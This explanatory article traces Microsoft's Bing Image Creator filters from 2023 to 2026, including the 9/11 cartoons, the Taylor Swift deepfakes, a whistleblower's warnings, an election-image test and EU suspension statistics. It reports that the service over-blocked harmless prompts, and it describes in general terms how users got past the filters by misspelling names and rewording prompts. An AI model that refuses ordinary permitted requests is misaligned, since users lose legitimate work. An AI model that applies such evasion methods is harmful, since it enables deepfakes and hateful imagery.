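The argument has some force. The people on 4chan knew what they were making, shared instructions for getting round the rules, and would have made racist pictures with whatever tool they had. People have used image editors like Adobe's Photoshop to make vile images for decades, and few blame Adobe. Microsoft could also point out that it did not rely only on users to behave well. It told Vice that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time, and it warned that people who repeatedly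 broke the rules could lose access, though it did not say how many had.

Fowler replied that Photoshop has never come with an instant "behead the pope" button. Forging a convincing picture by hand takes skill and hours of work, whereas Bing Image Creator needed a sentence and a few seconds. ADL similarly says that AI lets people produce hateful memes faster, in greater numbers and with almost no artistic training. Microsoft also had more control than Adobe over what people made. The Decoder says that Adobe cannot control its customers' images, and Adobe does not normally see them either. Microsoft received every prompt, generated every picture on computers it controlled, and had already chosen to check both.

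"Not intended" is also a weak defence when the misuse was easy to predict. Microsoft's policy already banned these kinds of images, and its partner had published the method. But the company could not predict every wording, which is a reasonable excuse for the cartoons. Biderman told Vice that general-purpose models "cannot be made safe" because what counts as safe depends on the setting, and a picture of Kirby in a plane is a good example. About a year later, Gizmodo's *Taylor Swift Pulling a 9/11 Gives Companies a Whole New Reason* found users making similar 9/11 pictures with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

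Blaming users is least convincing in McDuffie's case. He set out to defeat the filters, but he then told Microsoft twice how he had done it, and the prompt kept working until after a journalist had called.

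## How did Microsoft tighten the filters, and with what effect?

The fix for McDuffie's prompt was one of several changes Microsoft made to its filters between October 2023 and March 2024. Most followed bad publicity, and several blocked particular words. Users could often get round those blocks by rewording their prompts, and people with harmless requests complained that the service was refusing them.

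### The "twin towers" block

*Bing's AI image generator tries to block 'twin towers' prompts* (The Verge, 5 October 2023) reported that Bing Image Creator was refusing the terms "twin towers" and "world trade center". Some of the site's writers had made pictures of Nintendo's Mario flying a plane with the towers in view. After contacting Microsoft, the reporter tried to make a similar picture and got a content warning. A colleague got the same warning for the names of the buildings alone. By the evening of 5 October, The Verge had found that a reworded request still produced the towers.

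It is unclear when the block began. The Verge wrote that Microsoft "seems to have blocked" the terms after users found the loophole, and Microsoft would not comment on the timing. But a day earlier, 404 Media had described errors for both terms and for "9/11". Mezha.Media, citing that article, wrote that Microsoft had blocked all three. The Verge's writers may have made their Mario pictures without naming the towers, in which case the block could have been there all along. *Controversial creation* (Walia, 2023) presented the block as Microsoft's response to the scandal, but relied on other outlets' reports.

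It is unclear when the block began, but it did little to stop the cartoons. Microsoft told The Verge only that it would improve its systems "to help prevent the creation of harmful content".

### Harmless requests

Complaints about over-blocking grew within days. One user reported losing access after asking for "a cat with a cowboy hat and boots", according to PetaPixel's *Bing DALL-E 3 Users Left Frustrated Because of ‘Microsoft’s Censorship’*. Another asked for people dancing on a cake and got a ballerina standing next to one. When the user wrote a new prompt describing that picture, the service refused it.

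PetaPixel reported that Jez Corden of the news site Windows Central had generated cartoonish zombie-apocalypse fan art one week and found similar requests blocked the next. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that Microsoft had blocked more than a few phrases about the 11 September attacks.

Windows Central also found that Bing was blocking random images created by its own "surprise me" button. IBTimes UK repeated an estimate from The Indian Express that this happened about 30% of the time, but did not say how many attempts the estimate was based on. Users who press the button don't choose the subject, so these refusals were clearly the system's mistake. Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft replied to one complaint about false alarms: "Hmm. This is weird – checking."

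Some users may have mistaken an account suspension for a filter. In *Bing image creator every prompt blocked* (2023), a post on Microsoft's support forum, a user wrote that the service had blocked one prompt and then refused everything, including prompts that had worked before. Even a prompt for an orange with the insides of a watermelon failed. A filter that checked each prompt separately would probably not do this, but a restriction on the account would explain it.

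The service was over-blocking before the cartoons spread, however. 404 Media reported that it was already refusing "Julius Caesar" in September, and that users had complained since launch about refusals for "American flag" and pictures of geese. Microsoft told the site at the time that it was taking "a measured approach" and might block prompts that could be harmful even if they did not look it. The October scandal probably made the problem worse, but complaints on social media cannot show by how much, because people whose prompts worked had little reason to post.

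### The Disney ban

In November 2023, Microsoft briefly blocked the word "Disney". People had been making fake film posters with the Disney and Pixar logos since at least May, according to 404 Media, and a fake Pixar poster about the Holocaust had gone viral in October. A person familiar with Disney's approach told the Financial Times that Disney had reported concerns about its intellectual property. The Financial Times found that the service first refused the word, then accepted it but no longer drew the logo accurately.

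404 Media got different results the following Monday. The service first refused "Disney", but drew a slightly blurry logo when the reporter described the studio without naming it. A few minutes later, it accepted requests for the logo by name and drew it perfectly every time.

Microsoft may have been adjusting the filter while the reporter was testing it, or its servers may have been running different versions. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence of a lasting rule. Many people who type "Disney" don't want to make fake posters, which may be why the ban was so short.

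### The Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. 404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* traced them to 4chan and a Telegram channel where people were using Microsoft Designer, which also ran on DALL-E 3, to make such pictures of celebrities. CBS News reported that Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, had found that 4chan users made a game of producing lewd pictures of famous women. One thread encouraged them to get past the safeguards of several tools, including Designer and Bing Image Creator.

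This evidence shows that the group used Microsoft's tools, but not that those tools made the viral pictures of Swift. Microsoft investigated but could not confirm that the pictures came from Designer, according to DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, nevertheless called the images "alarming and terrible" and said "we have to act", GeekWire reported.

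Microsoft changed Designer within days. To get past the filters, users had been slightly misspelling celebrities' names and describing sexual pictures without sexual words. VentureBeat reported that 404 Media found neither method worked after the change. Fortune (2024) also reported that Microsoft had closed the misspelling loophole. Microsoft told VentureBeat that it had "strengthened our existing safety systems".

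The best sign that the change worked is that users who wanted it to fail complained. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes one who said "It's toast now" because requests for various celebrities were producing "generic girls". If the complaint was accurate, the service was drawing somebody else instead of refusing the prompt, much as ChatGPT did when it removed public figures' names. This is harder to get around than a blocklist, because a user who finds an accepted wording still doesn't get the celebrity.

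Neil Turkewitz, a former executive at the Recording Industry Association of America, objected that such measures might protect celebrities but not less famous people, VentureBeat reported. For Bing Image Creator, that gap was probably small at the time, because users could not upload photographs and DALL-E 3 could not draw the face of a private person whose name it had never learned.

News reports described this as a change to Designer, but it probably applied to Bing Image Creator too. Microsoft was then calling Bing Image Creator "Image Creator from Designer" and could not separate the two products' enforcement figures.

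### Shane Jones's warnings

Weeks before the Swift images spread, Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, had warned the company about DALL-E 3. Jones did not work on the image generator and tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). In early December 2023, he found a flaw that let him bypass some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, Jones wrote that the company told him to report the flaw to OpenAI himself, which he did.

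On 14 December, with the flaw still unfixed, Jones published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. His manager soon told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete it and would send a justification. Jones deleted the letter but wrote that the justification never came. At the end of January, he told members of Congress and Washington state's attorney general that the Swift images were the type of abuse he had feared. His letters do not describe the flaw in detail, so it is unclear whether the people who made those images used it.

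Much of Jones's later evidence concerned ordinary requests. The prompt "car accident" alone sometimes produced women in underwear or lingerie posing by the cars. "Pro choice" routinely produced pictures he called "insensitive or outright alarming", and the service also drew teenagers with realistic assault rifles. He sent the board committee an archive of more than 200 pictures that concerned him. But he wrote that the filters did "a pretty good job" of detecting widespread gun violence and blood.

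The "car accident" pictures are the most damaging of these examples because Microsoft could not blame the user. A prompt filter could have stopped them only by refusing every request for a picture of a car accident, so the output filter had to catch them. OpenAI had described the same tendency in its system card before DALL-E 3's wide release. Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Jones chose the pictures in his archive and did not say in his letters how many he generated in total, so the pictures can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

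Jones also criticised how Microsoft handled such reports. Its Office of Responsible AI received them through an email address that reached five employees, and it issued no tracking numbers. A senior leader on the product told him that the office did not forward reports to the product team. McDuffie and Fowler had no more success through other channels.

In February, Jones urged colleagues to take the generator off the market, in an internal post that drew more than 70,000 views. He also suggested adding warnings and changing the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". On 6 March, he wrote to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. He said Microsoft had made neither change and asked the FTC to help educate parents and teachers about the risks.

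O'Brien reported that the FTC confirmed receiving the letter but declined to comment further. Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's work testing its technology and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels", which he had just described as inadequate.

By 8 March, the service was blocking the terms "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis, according to a CNBC report summarised by The Decoder. It also refused to draw children playing with assault rifles. It still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. The refusal messages included a warning that repeated violations could "lead to automatic suspension of your access", Neowin reported. Microsoft attributed the changes to "continuously monitoring, making adjustments, and putting additional controls in place", according to GZERO Media.

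Jones had complained that an innocent phrase produced alarming pictures, and Microsoft's crude solution was to block the phrase. Someone who requested a poster for either side of the abortion debate now got a warning, and risked a suspension by trying again.

### A test with election images

In February 2024, after the Swift changes and before the March blocks, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) ran a more systematic test of four image generators. The nonprofit, which had traced 4chan's pictures on X, tried 40 prompts about the coming US presidential election on each one. Half were for compromising pictures of Joe Biden or Donald Trump, and half were for pictures that could support claims of voting fraud or intimidation.

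The researchers first tried each prompt as written, then made five attempts with altered wording. They counted a failure if either round produced a picture that matched the request and that at least two of three assessors considered realistic and misleading. The results therefore measure how often a persistent user could succeed rather than how often a single prompt got through.

Bing Image Creator blocked every picture of the candidates but failed on 75% of the voting prompts, the worst result of the four services. Its overall failure rate was 38%. ChatGPT Plus, which also used DALL-E 3, blocked all the candidate pictures too and failed on 55% of the voting prompts. Each half of the test had 20 prompts, so the two services differed by only four failures, 15 to 11. DreamStudio rarely refused a request, and it failed on only 40% partly because its pictures looked unrealistic.

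The result for candidates suggests an improvement. In late December, Fowler could make a picture of an injured Biden, whereas these researchers got no images of candidates, even though their usual tricks included describing a politician without the name. Microsoft had presumably become better at detecting public figures, perhaps through the January changes, though the two tests used different prompts.

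The voting prompts are harder to interpret because some of the pictures had legitimate uses. One prompt was for ballots in a dumpster, but others were for hundreds of people queuing to vote or a closed polling place, either of which could illustrate a news story. Microsoft's policy banned deceptive content about elections, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate acknowledged that the voting pictures did not appear to violate the companies' policies. Whether such a picture deceives anyone depends largely on a caption added later, which the filter cannot check. The 75% figure therefore probably overstates how often the filter failed to enforce Microsoft's rules.

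### The EU's requests

European regulators were also worried about elections. On 14 March 2024, the European Commission asked Microsoft about risks from Bing's generative AI features, including the image generator. Microsoft's reply left out internal documents and data that the Commission wanted. The Commission therefore sent a legally binding request on 17 May with a deadline of 27 May, according to its *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024).

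The European Commission suspected that Bing might have broken the Digital Services Act in how it handled chatbot errors, the viral spread of deepfakes, and automated manipulation that could mislead voters. Missing the deadline could have cost Microsoft up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus periodic penalties. The request was a step in an investigation, not a finding against the company. The Commission said it would decide its next steps after assessing the replies, but it is unclear what it decided.

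### Suspensions and appeals

Microsoft's DSA reports give the number of times the company temporarily or permanently restricted users' access to image generation, and the number of times users appealed. The monthly averages below are rounded.

| Period | Restrictions | Per month | Appeals | Per month | Products covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Aug–30 Sept 2023 | Not given | – | 0 | 0 | Bing |
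| Oct–Dec 2023 | 45,412 | 15,100 | 15,296 | 5,100 | All of Designer, including Bing Image Creator |
| Jan–June 2024 | 26,318 | 4,400 | 13,284 | 2,200 | Bing Image Creator, including its use in Designer and Copilot |
| July–Dec 2024 | 13,687 | 2,300 | 6,591 | 1,100 | Bing Image Creator, including its use in Copilot and other products |
| Jan–June 2025 | 8,253 | 1,400 | 3,711 | 600 | Bing Image Creator, including its use in Copilot Search and other products |
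| July–Dec 2025 | Not given | – | Not given | – | – |
| Jan–June 2026 | Not given | – | 1,817 | 300 | Bing Image Creator and Bing Video Creator |

The table has no count of restrictions on image generation for August and September 2023 because Microsoft gave none. There may have been some restrictions, since users had complained of one-hour bans that July. A copy of the late 2025 report on an unofficial site, attributed to Microsoft, has no separate figures for Bing Image Creator. For early 2026, Microsoft gave only the number of appeals. The figure for appeals in early 2024 comes from the web version of the report, because Microsoft printed it in the PDF as "13,2847", with a footnote number attached to the end.

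Even so, the late 2023 figure is about 590 times the figure for Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, whose users the company restricted only 77 times in the same three months. Either far more people were trying to get around the image filters, or Microsoft was much quicker to suspend people for trying.

Monthly restrictions then fell by 91% between late 2023 and the first half of 2025, when Microsoft reported 8,253. Some of the early drop may reflect a change in what Microsoft counted, since the first figure covered the whole Designer service, but the fall continued afterwards, when the scope changed less. Bing's average monthly users in the EU rose from about 116 million in late 2023 to 133 million in early 2025, so a loss of search users does not explain the fall, though the number of people using the image generator could still have fallen.

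Suspensions might have declined because better filters discouraged people from trying to get round them. But the most persistent users might also have moved to other tools or lost their accounts for good, and Microsoft might have raised its threshold for a suspension. Even weaker filters could have caused the decline, because a forbidden prompt that no filter flags is unlikely to lead to a suspension.

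Microsoft attributed all the restrictions to "users attempting to bypass" its safety systems, which is hard to reconcile with the complaints of October 2023. An automated system might flag someone who reworded a harmless request after a mistaken refusal as trying to evade the filter. The reports don't give the number of mistaken suspensions.

The appeals figures cannot fill that gap, mainly because Microsoft did not publish how many appeals succeeded. They also don't show what share of suspended users objected. In early 2024 there was about one appeal for every two restrictions, but one person could appeal several times, and Microsoft counted restrictions by "instances", so the same account could appear more than once. Microsoft also counted appeals worldwide without stating whether the restrictions were worldwide too.
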